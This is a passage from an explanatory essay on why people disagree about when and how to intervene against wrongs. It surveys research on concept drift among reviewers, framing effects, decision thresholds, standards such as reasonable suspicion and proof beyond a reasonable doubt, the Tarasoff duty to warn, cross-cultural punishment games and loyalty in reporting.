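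Eighty-four students then acted as ethics board members and approved or rejected 240 proposals. For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, the share was a third for the first 96 proposals and then fell in steps to about 4 percent, or about three of the last 72. The students for whom the share fell became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while the others did not change how they judged them.

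Levari and colleagues conclude that the students' concept of "unethical" had expanded. Some students may instead have thought that a reviewer who hardly ever rejects anything isn't doing the job properly. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, but either way, the students judged similar proposals more strictly because fewer bad ones were coming in.

Nobody seems to have repeated the ethics experiment directly. According to the open-science page *Prevalence-induced concept change*, published by FORRT, a researcher has nominated the article for replication and is looking for collaborators. Later work on simpler judgments supports the effect but shows that it depends on feedback. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) report that people without feedback count more ambiguous items as targets when targets become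 rare. People who are told after each answer whether they were right do the opposite and miss a larger share of the targets. In Lyu and colleagues' own experiment, 24 medical experts and 26 novices looked for cancerous blood cells. With feedback, both groups missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when those cells were rare, though the experts were less affected.

Someone who reviews flagged messages all day is in much the same position as the students. Suppose a reviewer sees 80 clear threats and 100 ambiguous messages a day. If the clear threats fall to 10 a day and she starts reporting 10 more of the ambiguous messages, she will have added as many reports as there are clear threats left. She might conclude that the problem has shrunk much less than it has. After a surge of violent messages, she could make the opposite mistake and let through milder threats that she would once have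 reported.

She is also unlikely to get much feedback. If she reports a man and the police visit him, she may never find out whether he would have hurt anyone. In a Harvard University article that Medical Xpress (2018) republished, Daniel Gilbert, one of the researchers, said that being aware of the problem isn't enough to prevent it and that no one yet knows what would be enough. Mixing in old cases with settled answers is a plausible safeguard, because it would keep clear threats from becoming rare and give her some feedback. But feedback can also make people miss rare targets, so a company would have to test whether this helps.

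Checking whether reviewers agree might not reveal the drift. Reviewers who share a queue would probably become stricter together, so their agreement could stay high while their threshold moved. Reviewers with different queues could drift apart even if they started with the same threshold. Replacing them with software might not solve the problem. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a later paper with a similar title, reports that a standard AI model for sequential learning drifted in the opposite direction from Levari's students, favouring whichever category had become more common.

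### Wording, order and language

In the best-known experiment on wording, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. Only 22 percent preferred it when it was described as a programme under which 400 people would die.

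Most effects of wording on moral judgment are much smaller. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same options by either their good or their bad outcomes, such as lives saved or lives lost. The researchers measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. When different people saw each wording, *d* was 0.50. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and correcting for this reduced *d* to 0.22.

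If half of a group approves of something under one wording, and people's attitudes follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.22 means that about 59 percent would approve under the other wording, and a *d* of 0.50 means that 69 percent would. A nine-point change is modest, but it could turn a minority into a majority when opinion is closely divided.

These averages don't show how many people change their minds. In an earlier meta-analysis, Joanna Demaree-Cotton concluded that about 80 percent of people's moral intuitions don't change with the wording. She based this on the difference between the percentages of people who gave a judgment under each wording. McDonald and colleagues object that this hides differences between people. For example, if 60 percent approve under one wording and 40 percent under the other, at least 20 percent of people must be sensitive to the wording. But everyone could be,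 if 60 percent would approve only under the first wording and the other 40 percent only under the second. So a small average effect could mean that wording moves nearly everyone slightly, or that it moves many people in opposite directions. To tell these apart, researchers have to show the same people both wordings, and only 19 of the 109 articles included experiments that did.

Several studies since 1996 have also found that people judge the same scenarios differently when they read them in a different order, but McDonald and colleagues did not estimate the average size of this effect. They also cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, which found that influences such as bad smells in the room affect moral judgments less than many psychologists had claimed.

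The language in which people read a question can also affect their answers. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples totaling 9,672 participants and found that people are somewhat more willing to sacrifice one person for several when they read a dilemma in a foreign language. The effect size, on a scale very similar to *d*, was 0.23 overall and 0.32 for dilemmas like Footbridge, which involve harming someone directly. For judgments of everyday wrongs it was 0.12, too small to distinguish from no effect. Reading in a foreign language may therefore change ordinary severity judgments less than it changes answers to dramatic dilemmas.

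Support for an intervention policy can depend on whether it is described by its successes or its errors. If nine in ten of a company's reports to the police are justified, the company can say they are right 90 percent of the time, and a critic can say they are wrong 10 percent of the time. With a framing effect of average size, a policy that 46 percent of people support under the critic's description would have about 55 percent support under the company's. Wording could similarly affect polls about whether online services should report their users.

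## How sure people think one must be before acting

Two neighbours both put the chance of a beating at 60 percent, but only one called the police at once, because they disagree about how much evidence is enough. They could still agree completely about how bad domestic violence is.

### Weighing one mistake against the other

Decision theory offers a rule for such cases. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected person is guilty. *B* is how much better it is to intervene against a guilty person than to leave him alone, and *C* is how much worse it is to intervene against an innocent person than to leave him alone. Intervening gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it gains

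pB − (1 − p)C

This is above zero when

p > C / (C + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss from wrongly intervening to the gain from rightly intervening. If the loss is one ninth of the gain, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. If the two are equal, it is 50 percent, and if the loss is nine times the gain, it is 90 percent.

Doctors call this the threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be for treating and not treating to be equally good. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria and lung cancer as examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it isn't very probable, but she will want to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

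The rule gives a threshold of 60 percent when the harm of a false call is one and a half times the benefit of a correct one. If the neighbours have to decide now, the one who calls must think the ratio is lower, and the one who doesn't must think it is higher. The one who doesn't call may have seen police officers hurt someone, or may doubt that a visit would protect the woman next door. Neither reason concerns how wrong it is to beat a partner. The rule also leaves out waiting, which may be better than either choice if she can listen for another minute.

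Agreeing on absolute severity doesn't determine the threshold either. Stopping a worse wrong usually does more good, which raises B and lowers the threshold. But falsely accusing a man of rape also harms him more than falsely accusing him of shoplifting, which raises C. If both double, the threshold stays the same. Around 1970, Rita Simon and Linda Mahan asked judges how probable guilt had to be for them to convict someone of each of 14 crimes, including murder and forgery. According to *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), the answers differed only slightly between crimes. The judges presumably had in mind that the law sets one standard for all 14.

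People seem to respond to harms and benefits, though not exactly as the rule prescribes. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, descriptions of patients who might have a blood clot in the lung or a relapse of leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat when the benefits of treatment were smaller relative to its harms. A model that added regret and intuition predicted their choices better than the rule alone. The researchers had told participants the correct threshold for the first version of each case, which may have encouraged them to think in terms of thresholds.

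Even a high probability of guilt doesn't satisfy everyone if it rests only on statistics. Suppose 99 of 100 prisoners join in killing a guard, and nobody can tell which one didn't. Each prisoner is 99 percent likely to be guilty, but many people would refuse to convict any of them on that basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* notes that experiments have confirmed this reluctance, and that philosophers disagree about whether it is a bias. Similarly, a neighbour might call the police if hearing a blow made her 60 percent sure of violence next door, but not if statistics about similar couples gave the same probability.

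### What doctors mean by "reasonable suspicion"

American states require doctors and some other professionals to report suspected child abuse. Most of the laws use the word "suspicion", and lawyers commonly summarise the threshold as "reasonable suspicion". For *Reasonable suspicion*, Levi and Brown (2005) surveyed all 2,051 members of the Pennsylvania chapter of the American Academy of Pediatrics in 2004 to find out what the phrase meant to them, and 1,249 replied. The pediatricians imagined that they had examined a child whose injury might be due to abuse and had gathered as much information as they could. They then said how likely abuse would have to be for them to have reasonable suspicion.

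Thirty-five percent of the doctors chose a probability between 10 and 35 percent, 25 percent chose 40 to 50 percent, another 25 percent chose 60 to 70 percent, and 15 percent chose at least 75 percent. Answers differed little between experienced doctors and trainees, or between doctors who considered themselves experts on child abuse and those who didn't.

If these answers show when the doctors think a report is justified, the doctors differ widely on how the harm of a false report compares with the good of a correct one. A threshold of 10 percent makes sense if a false report does one ninth as much harm as a correct report does good, and a threshold of 75 percent makes sense if it does three times as much harm. Those ratios differ by a factor of 27. But some of the doctors may have been guessing what the law means rather than weighing the harm and good themselves.

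Levi and Brown also asked the question using a list of an injury's possible explanations in order of likelihood, which doctors often make. Twelve percent of the pediatricians said abuse would have to rank first or second, 41 percent said third or fourth, and 47 percent said fifth or lower, in some cases tenth.

Eighty-five percent of the pediatricians gave contradictory answers to the two questions. They commonly required a probability of 50 to 60 percent but also accepted a rank of fourth or fifth. If abuse ranks fourth among the possible explanations, at least three others are as likely or likelier, so its probability can't exceed 25 percent. This calculation assumes that only one explanation can be true, but a child can have both brittle bones and violent parents. Such overlaps are unlikely to account for so many contradictions, though, and most of these doctors probably had no fixed threshold.

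Specialists did no better. Levi and Whitehead (2008), in *Child Abuse Experts Show Wide Variability in Setting the Threshold for Reporting*, put the same questions to members of the Helfer Society, an honour society for experts on child abuse. The 81 who replied gave probabilities from 10 to 100 percent, and 84 percent of them were inconsistent. *Mandated reporting thresholds for community professionals* (2012), which covered 1,233 people outside medicine and research, found that 83 percent were inconsistent. People also differed when they described reasonable suspicion in words. One Helfer Society expert wrote "any concern" and another "a belief that abuse has occurred". According to *What Is Reasonable Suspicion of Child Abuse?*, the descriptions that 1,012 of the Pennsylvania pediatricians wrote fell into four distinct groups.

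The American duty to report could have caused some of this confusion, but German doctors, who have no such duty, are just as divided. German law lets them report when they have *gewichtige Anhaltspunkte*, roughly "weighty evidence". *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) asked 1,581 German pediatricians Levi and Brown's questions. The Germans were somewhat more cautious, with 63 percent requiring abuse to be among the top three explanations, compared with 48 percent of the Americans. But pediatricians within each country differed more than the two countries did. Fewer than one in ten of the German doctors contacted took part, and the surveys were 15 years apart, so the comparison between countries is rough and much less certain than the disagreement within each.

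All of these questions concern an imaginary probability, but doctors with a real patient have to estimate the probability themselves, and they disagree about it. In *Reasonable suspicion in reporting child maltreatment*, Berthold, Jud and colleagues (2021) asked German pediatricians and pediatric surgeons how probable abuse was in the case of a baby who was too young to crawl, had a broken thigh bone and had reached a doctor only after a considerable delay. About 71 percent thought abuse highly probable and 7 percent thought it certain, but 19 percent called the probability medium and 3 percent low or nil. Two doctors with the same threshold could therefore make different decisions about this baby.

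In the same survey, 20 percent of the doctors and therapists who were certain that the child in their case was a victim of maltreatment would not have reported it to child protection services. Training in child protection made participants more likely to see grounds for suspicion but had no clear effect on whether they would report.

### Percentages from judges and jurors

Courts have long used graded standards of proof. In 1982, C.M.A. McCauliff published a survey in which 195 federal judges translated such standards into percentages. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* repeated the exercise between 2007 and 2012 with 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts. The table shows their answers.

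| Standard | Typical use | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Briefly stopping or frisking someone | 42.1% | 22.5 |
| Probable cause | Arresting or searching someone | 49.7% | 16.6 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Deciding an ordinary civil case | 54.4% | 5.4 |
| Substantial probability | Detaining someone before trial | 55.3% | 17.6 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending someone's parental rights | 73.4% | 10.6 |
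| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Convicting someone of a crime | 90.1% | 7.0 |

The averages rise roughly as they should under the law, although probable cause ought to be clearly lower than preponderance of the evidence. They are fairly stable over time. The judges in McCauliff's study averaged 90.3 percent for proof beyond a reasonable doubt and 45.5 percent for probable cause, though only 30.9 percent for reasonable suspicion.

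Judges differ most about reasonable suspicion, the standard for the earliest and least drastic intervention. A judge one standard deviation below the average would allow a police stop if the officer had about a 20 percent chance of being right, while a judge one standard deviation above it would require about 65 percent. At 40 percent, only the first judge would allow the stop. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* reports that judges agree more about the standards that decide trials.

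That uniformity is partly an effect of the percentage scale, which leaves little room for thresholds near 100 to differ. For proof beyond a reasonable doubt, judges one standard deviation below and above the average would convict at about 83 and 97 percent certainty. By the decision rule, the lower threshold implies that a false conviction is about 5 times as bad as a correct one is good, and the higher threshold implies that it is about 33 times as bad. These ratios differ by a factor of about seven, as do those for reasonable suspicion. Judges may therefore disagree just as much about how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other when they convict as when they review a stop.

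Lay people distinguish less sharply than judges between standards of proof. In Simon and Mahan's research, judges put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 8.9 out of 10 and preponderance of the evidence at 6.1, while 69 people who had served as jurors in Illinois put them at 7.9 and 7.3. These jurors would have needed almost as much certainty to award damages as to convict someone of a crime.

More recent surveys also find wide variation. YouGov asked Britons how accurate a decisive piece of evidence would have to be to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The most common answer was at least 99 percent, but only 15 percent of respondents chose it, and 14 percent required 100 percent accuracy. In *Beyond a reasonable doubt* (2026), 220 lay people defined the phrase in their own words, and their definitions were vague and varied. Participants who felt they understood an official definition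 were more confident about applying it and expected fewer wrongful verdicts. Being confident about a standard doesn't mean that a person shares it with others, so jurors may not notice that they are applying different standards.

People's thresholds also fit poorly with how bad they say each kind of mistake is. The US Supreme Court has often quoted William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the decision rule gives a threshold of 10/11, or 91 percent, which is very close to the judges' average. But the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* describes surveys of more than 12,000 Americans in which 63 percent thought the two mistakes equally harmful. Under the rule, those people should convict anyone they think is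 more than 50 percent likely to be guilty, though few of them would probably endorse that.

People's views of wrongful convictions and false acquittals affect some of their decisions. Mock jurors who thought false acquittals were at least as bad as wrongful convictions were more likely to convict. In newer experiments by the Duke University centre, these views also affected whether people acting as eyewitnesses would identify a suspect, but had little effect on whether people would call the police about a stranger fiddling with a doorknob at night. The researchers think people decide whether to call by instinct. It is also possible that the researchers' questions about convicting the innocent don't measure how people feel about sending an officer to question a man who has lost his keys.

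### Warning the person a patient threatens

Psychotherapists sometimes have to judge whether a patient will commit a wrong. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

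Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person. The duty also applies if they should have determined this by the standards of their profession. People call this the duty to warn, but a therapist can sometimes meet it in other ways, such as by telling the police. Other states later wrote their own rules, and some permit a warning without requiring one.

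The court gave no probability at which a danger becomes serious. Because a warning can save a life, the decision rule could justify warning even when violence is very unlikely. If a correct warning does 50 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the threshold is about 2 percent. But therapists who warned at 2 percent would break the confidence of many harmless patients, and patients who expected this might stop mentioning violent thoughts. The right threshold depends largely on how much weight a therapist gives to that loss of trust.

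The ruling refers to the standards of the profession, which assumes that therapists largely share them. Therapists may not even know what the law requires. *Psychologists' Knowledge of Their States' Laws Pertaining to Tarasoff-Type Situations* (Pabian, Welfel and Beebe, 2009) surveyed psychologists in four states and found that about three quarters were misinformed about their own state's law. Many thought they had to warn when they didn't, or that a warning was their only option. The study tested legal knowledge, so it doesn't show how likely violence would have to be before those psychologists acted. If pediatricians are any guide, therapists who knew the law would still disagree widely about that.

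Experience probably won't bring their thresholds together, because therapists, like people who review flagged messages, seldom find out whether a warning was needed.

### Whether later checks make a shared number unnecessary

One defence of vague standards is that the person who reports a suspicion doesn't decide the outcome. Krase, writing for social workers, stresses that they don't have to prove abuse and that a report is not an accusation. Investigators follow up, and a court requires much stronger evidence before it takes a child away. These checks reduce C, because a mistaken report leads to some questions rather than punishment. A low threshold is then reasonable, and it matters less if one doctor reports at 20 percent and another at 40.

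Verbal standards can also leave useful room for judgment. The law professor Orin Kerr argues against putting a number on probable cause because the police affidavits that judges read often omit important facts. Judges who look for a "fair probability" can allow for this intuitively, he argues, whereas a number would lead them to ignore those intuitions and make them more prone to cognitive biases. This argument is convincing for experienced judges who know what affidavits tend to leave out, but less so for a teacher who reports one family in her whole career.

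The main weakness of relying on checks is that they apply only to cases that someone reports. A pediatrician who reports only when abuse is at least 75 percent likely won't report a child who has a 50 percent chance of being a victim, so no investigator hears about the child. Checks can therefore correct for people who report too readily but not for people who report too seldom. They can also fail, as the campus police did with Poddar, and they burden innocent people. Levi and Whitehead put the number of investigations of suspected child abuse in the United States at more than 2.5 million a year.

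An institution that checks reports badly can also lose people's trust and make them less willing to submit reports. In interviews described by the American Psychiatric Association, clinicians who hadn't reported suspected abuse often said they feared that child protection agencies wouldn't investigate. These clinicians expected less good to come of a report, so under the decision rule they would need to be surer of the abuse before reporting it.

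Levi told Relias Media that giving reporters even a ballpark figure would improve agreement, though not make it perfect. Experiments with mock juries support him. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes work by Kagehiro and Stanton in which changing the verbal definition of a standard of proof did not affect students' verdicts. When the researchers instead told students to require 51, 71 or 91 percent certainty, higher figures led to more acquittals.

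Defining a phrase in an official document may not be enough, though. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reserves "very likely" for probabilities above 90 percent, but in a survey of 556 people, respondents took it to mean between 65 and 75 percent. The researchers found that readers understood such phrases best when the number appeared next to the words. A company that asks its reviewers to look for "credible and imminent" threats could also put a number next to the phrase. Its reviewers would still have to estimate how probable each threat was, and the German doctors disagreed on such an estimate even when they all read the same description of one baby.

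## Who people think should act, and how

Suppose the woman who heard a crash through her wall learns that her neighbour is beating his partner, and everyone else in the building agrees that this is a serious wrong. They could still disagree about whether the police should step in or the man's brother, who might get him to listen when an officer couldn't.

### Confronting, gossiping, avoiding or doing nothing

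The widest survey of how people think others should respond to wrongs covers much smaller ones. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) questioned 22,863 people, most of them students, about ten scenes. In four scenes, someone did something out of place, such as singing in a library or listening to music on headphones at a funeral. Another was an animation about sharing. As *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* describes it, four coloured triangles take turns collecting circles from a common pile until the purple one grabs all that are left. In the other five scenes, someone reacted to another person's behaviour, perhaps too harshly, such as by getting physically aggressive over an insult.

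Participants rated the behaviour in each scene, and four responses to it, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate). The responses were making an angry remark, gossiping about the person, avoiding the person in future, and doing nothing.

In almost every country, the worse people thought a behaviour was, the more appropriate they found angry remarks, gossip and avoidance, and the less appropriate they found doing nothing. But the response with the highest average rating was an angry remark in 26 countries and doing nothing in the other 31. In 17 of those 31, people rated gossip above angry remarks and avoidance, and in Thailand they rated avoidance above the other two.

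Countries disagree less than a count of their favourite responses suggests. Across all countries, the average rating was 2.67 for doing nothing and 2.61 for an angry remark, so a tiny change in the ratings could give a country a new favourite. Gossip averaged 2.40 and avoidance 2.02. Physical confrontation, which the researchers measured using different scenes, averaged 1.80.

The differences between countries are related to income, though. People in poorer countries found physical confrontation more appropriate (the correlation with median income was −0.67), while people in richer countries found gossip more appropriate (0.58). Where people were more accepting of one, they tended to be less accepting of the other. This negative relationship is partly an artefact, because the researchers adjusted everyone's ratings to have the same average, so a high rating for one response had to be offset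 by lower ratings elsewhere. But each person gave 50 ratings, so the adjustment probably explains little of the relationship.

People within a country also preferred much the same responses from one wrong to another. Where they approved of gossiping about the greedy triangle, they generally approved of gossiping about the man with the headphones too. Local custom therefore seems to influence a good deal how people think one should respond to a small wrong, even when they agree about how bad it is.

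None of these wrongs would justify calling the police, and participants couldn't choose that response. People in Thailand and Sweden might agree much more about what to do if they saw a stabbing. The researchers also recruited mostly in cities with universities, so they don't know whether villagers would give the same answers.

### Paying to punish a stranger

People can say a response is appropriate without giving anything up, but in games designed by economists, they have to give up money to punish someone. Anthropologists have run these games in small communities around the world.

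*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) tested 1,762 adults from 15 populations, including hunter-gatherers, herders, farmers and American students. In its third-party punishment game, the first player receives one day's local wage and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A third player receives half a day's wage and can pay a fifth of it to punish the first player, who then loses three times what the punishment cost. If the day's wage is $100 and the first player keeps $90, the third player can pay $10 to reduce the first player's money to $60. The players don't know who the others are and play only once.

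In every population, more people were willing to punish the first player when that player gave away less. Overall, two thirds paid to punish someone who gave nothing, but the share ranged from about 28 percent among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania to over 90 percent among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya. The population a person came from explained 38 percent of the variation in how stingy a division had to be before people punished it, while age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth together explained 11 percent.

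The researchers found a similar pattern when the second player could reject an offer, which left both players with nothing. Overall, 56.5 percent of second players rejected an offer of a tenth of the money. Fewer than 15 percent did so in five societies, and more than 60 percent did in four others.

This is much the same disagreement as the one between Ada, Ben and Cleo, but with real money. The populations mostly agreed that giving less was worse, but differed in how little someone had to give before they would act. In six of the 14 non-student populations, though, some people also rejected offers of more than half, and were more likely to do so the larger the offer was.

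### Punishing people who did nothing wrong

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter used a different game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, which they could exchange for money, and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed gave each of the four players 0.4 tokens. If all four contributed all their tokens, each ended up with 0.4 × 80 = 32. But a player who kept all 20 while the others contributed all of theirs got 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44.

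In one version of the game, players could see what the others had contributed and then punish them. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the person punished. Students in every city punished people who had contributed less than they had, and the harshness of the punishment differed only slightly between cities.

In some cities, students also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne but common in places such as Muscat and Athens. People cooperated less where it was common. When punishment was possible, average contributions ranged from 29 percent of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 90 percent in the most cooperative.

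Revenge probably explains part of the antisocial punishment. Players didn't learn who had punished them, but they could guess it was someone who had contributed a lot, and those who had just been punished were harsher on high contributors in the next round. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with weaker norms of civic cooperation and weaker rule of law.

A witness who confronts a wrongdoer risks retaliation. Where retaliation is common, she may completely agree that he deserves to be stopped but want someone else to do it. The police would be the obvious choice, but in a country where the rule of law is weak, she may not trust them.

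### What the games leave out

These games settle some questions that surveys leave open, because players lose real money if they punish, and they see the exact amounts, so they can't disagree about what happened. The results are good evidence that some people in very different societies will pay to punish a stranger, and that the proportion varies enormously. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues reached a similar overall conclusion in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*.

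It is much harder to infer from the games who would intervene in a fight or report a crime. A player who punishes someone faces no physical danger and never has to meet the person again. The third player also can't ask the first to reconsider, warn others about him or refer the matter to someone with authority. *Why we don't always punish* cites recent research in which people didn't always choose punishment when other ways of restoring justice were available. The Hadza may deal with selfish people in ways the experimenters didn't offer them. As nomads, for example, they can move away from a neighbour who won't share.

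People could also disagree about whether the first player does anything wrong. He keeps money that an experimenter has just given him, which is very different from taking somebody's wages. A Tsimane player who declines to punish him may think he was entitled to keep it. So we can't tell from the games whether players who don't punish have a high threshold for punishing or a different view of what is unfair.

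### Punishing the offender or reforming him

People who agree that an offender deserves a response may disagree about what it should achieve. In *To punish or repair?*, Petersen, Sell and colleagues (2012) argue that people make two separate judgments. The seriousness of the crime determines how strong a response they want. Whether they want to punish the offender or rehabilitate him depends mostly on what they expect of him in the future. The researchers think making these judgments separately was useful when people lived in small groups, where driving away a skilled hunter or a cousin could do more harm than his offence had.

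The researchers tested the theory on 4,116 Danish secondary-school students, who read about a robbery with assault, an act of vandalism and a rape. For each case, the students rated how serious the crime was, how likely the offender was to do something similar again, how severe the sanction should be, and whether it should aim to punish or to rehabilitate. The researchers converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, 0.39 means that students who gave the highest possible seriousness rating wanted a sanction 0.39 points more severe than those who gave the lowest, if their other ratings were the same.

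| Crime | Effect of seriousness on severity of sanction | Effect of seriousness on preferring rehabilitation | Effect of low expected reoffending on preferring rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery with assault | 0.39 | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.38 |
| Vandalism | 0.20 | −0.14 | 0.27 |
| Rape | 0.54 | −0.08 (not significant) | 0.29 |

Students who thought a crime was more serious wanted a more severe sanction, but for the two violent crimes they were no more likely to choose punishment over rehabilitation. Two people could therefore agree on how serious a robbery was and still disagree about whether to imprison the robber or treat his addiction.

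Seriousness could still matter to this choice, because Petersen and colleagues analysed each crime separately and compared only students who had read about the same crime. Even if most people wanted to rehabilitate vandals and punish rapists, the numbers in the table could have come out the same. Students probably also disagreed little about how serious the rape was, which would make any effect of seriousness hard to detect.

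Petersen and colleagues also varied some details about the offenders. Half of the students read that the vandal had committed three similar crimes before, and the other half read that he had a clean record. His record strongly affected whether they expected him to reoffend but barely affected how serious they thought the vandalism was. The rapist was a young man who either came from an immigrant background or was doing his military service. Students who were hostile to immigrants thought the immigrant was more likely to reoffend and were less inclined to rehabilitate him, but they didn't rate his crime as more serious.

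That last result suggests that checking severity ratings for bias can miss it. Reviewers could rate the same act equally serious no matter who committed it, but still recommend counselling for one man and a police visit for another.

In a smaller American experiment, 138 undergraduates read about a knife attack. Half also read that the attacker managed a local car-parts shop, was deeply sorry and had never caused trouble before. Students who thought he could become a productive member of society were more likely to prefer a rehabilitation programme to prison. The perceived seriousness of the attack did not significantly affect that choice, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect.

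If people's responses depend on an offender's future value to them, they should disagree most about offenders whom some of them know, because the same man can be one person's cousin and another's competitor.

### When the wrongdoer is a friend or relative

Britain's pandemic "rule of six" banned gatherings of more than six people. When YouGov asked Britons whom they would report to the police for breaking it, 32 percent said they would report strangers, but only 24 percent would report their next-door neighbours. Even among Conservative voters, who were the most willing to report people, only 8 percent would report their immediate family. The offence was the same each time, so these differences can't come from people's views of how serious it was.

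Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, found the same tendency for seven offences, from taking $1 out of a tip jar to fatally stabbing a shop owner. They asked 83 Americans how likely they would be to report each one, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). The average fell from 5.32 for a stranger to 5.02 for an acquaintance, 4.48 for a close friend and 4.27 for a close family member. (Waytz and colleagues call all such reports whistleblowing, a word that more often refers to exposing wrongdoing in an organisation.)

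One group of researchers thinks people who witness a wrong are torn between fairness, which requires treating everyone alike, and loyalty, which requires favouring one's own. To test this, they had 142 people write short essays about why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. Those who argued for justice were then more willing to report people (4.98, compared with 4.47 for those who argued for loyalty). The essays made a large difference to whether people would report a family member (4.44 compared with 3.56) but hardly any to whether they would report a stranger (5.48 compared with 5.37). The effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment with 151 people.

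Ten minutes of essay writing can't have much changed how bad participants thought theft or murder was. It may have changed how much weight they gave to loyalty, or it may only have shown them what answer the researchers wanted. When Waytz and colleagues repeated the experiment, they tried to rule out the second possibility by presenting the essay and the questions as two unrelated studies, and hardly anyone reported being suspicious.

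Loyalty can also be a reason to report someone. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often have to choose between two loyalties, for example to their immediate colleagues and to a larger group that includes them. An accountant who reports her manager's fraud may be disloyal to her team and loyal to the firm.

In a 2018 YouGov survey, more Britons said they would definitely report someone close to them for murder (77 percent) than for domestic violence (47 percent), assault (37 percent) or shoplifting (13 percent). But in *Punish or Protect?* (2019), Weidman, Sowden and colleagues found across ten studies with 2,847 participants that people expected to protect those close to them, particularly when the wrong was severe. *Commit a crime?*, a University of Michigan article about the research, gives theft, blackmail and groping as examples of severe wrongs.

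The two findings are compatible if the gap between how people treat strangers and how they treat those they love grows with severity. Suppose 30 percent of people would report a stranger for a minor offence and 15 percent would report a brother, while for a serious offence the figures are 90 and 50 percent. More people would report their brother for the serious offence, but the gap would have grown from 15 points to 40. The YouGov list also includes murder, which is far worse than blackmail, and loyalty may no longer stop people from reporting a crime that serious.

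Ideas of what loyalty requires also differ between cultures. Waytz and colleagues suggested that people in many Asian cultures might be more tolerant of unfair but loyal behaviour, because those cultures value loyalty so highly. Baldwin, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, found the opposite when they compared Americans with Japanese people. Participants imagined a police officer asking them about a crime they had seen someone they knew commit. On a scale from 1 to 6, willingness to protect a close friend or relative averaged 4.51 among Americans and 3.56 among Japanese participants. The gap was much smaller for more distant acquaintances (3.45 and 3.15).

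Americans mostly thought the loyal thing to do was keep quiet, while Japanese participants were much more likely to consider it loyal to tell the officer. When Baldwin and colleagues let people describe in their own words what they would do about a close friend or relative, Americans more often wrote that they would help the person, for example by warning them about the police, and Japanese participants that they would persuade the person to put things right, for example by turning themselves in. About equal numbers in each country said they would report the person themselves.

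People who won't call the police about a friend may still want to deal with him themselves. *The Relational Nature of Punishment* (2026) reports five experiments with 2,170 participants in total. When someone who had wronged a third person was close to the participants, they wanted the authorities to punish him less than if he were more distant. But they were more likely to confront him directly and wanted to punish him more themselves. Reluctance to report a friend can therefore reflect a view about who should deal with him, not just a wish to let him off. A company that discovers a stranger's threat in its records can't deal with him as a friend would, because it has no personal relationship with him.

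In September 2025, YouGov asked 11,225 Americans whether they would turn in a family member or close friend who had committed a serious crime. Fifty-seven percent said they definitely or probably would, 20 percent said they wouldn't, and 21 percent weren't sure (Rascius, 2025, *Would you turn in a family member who committed serious crime?*). Republicans (69 percent) were more willing than Democrats (51 percent) or independents (50 percent). The question covered only turning the person in, so the results don't show support for other responses.

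YouGov's *Most wouldn't turn in their close family* (2014) found that most Americans wouldn't report a close relative to the police, the reverse of the 2025 result, although 60 percent would have reported a co-worker. Public opinion may have changed in 11 years, but the questions were also very different. In 2014, people imagined seeing a picture of a suspect who looked like someone they knew, so they couldn't be certain the person was guilty. They could also choose to tell the person instead of the police. The 2025 question treated the person's guilt as certain and didn't offer the option of talking to them instead.

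### What people do when they see a wrong

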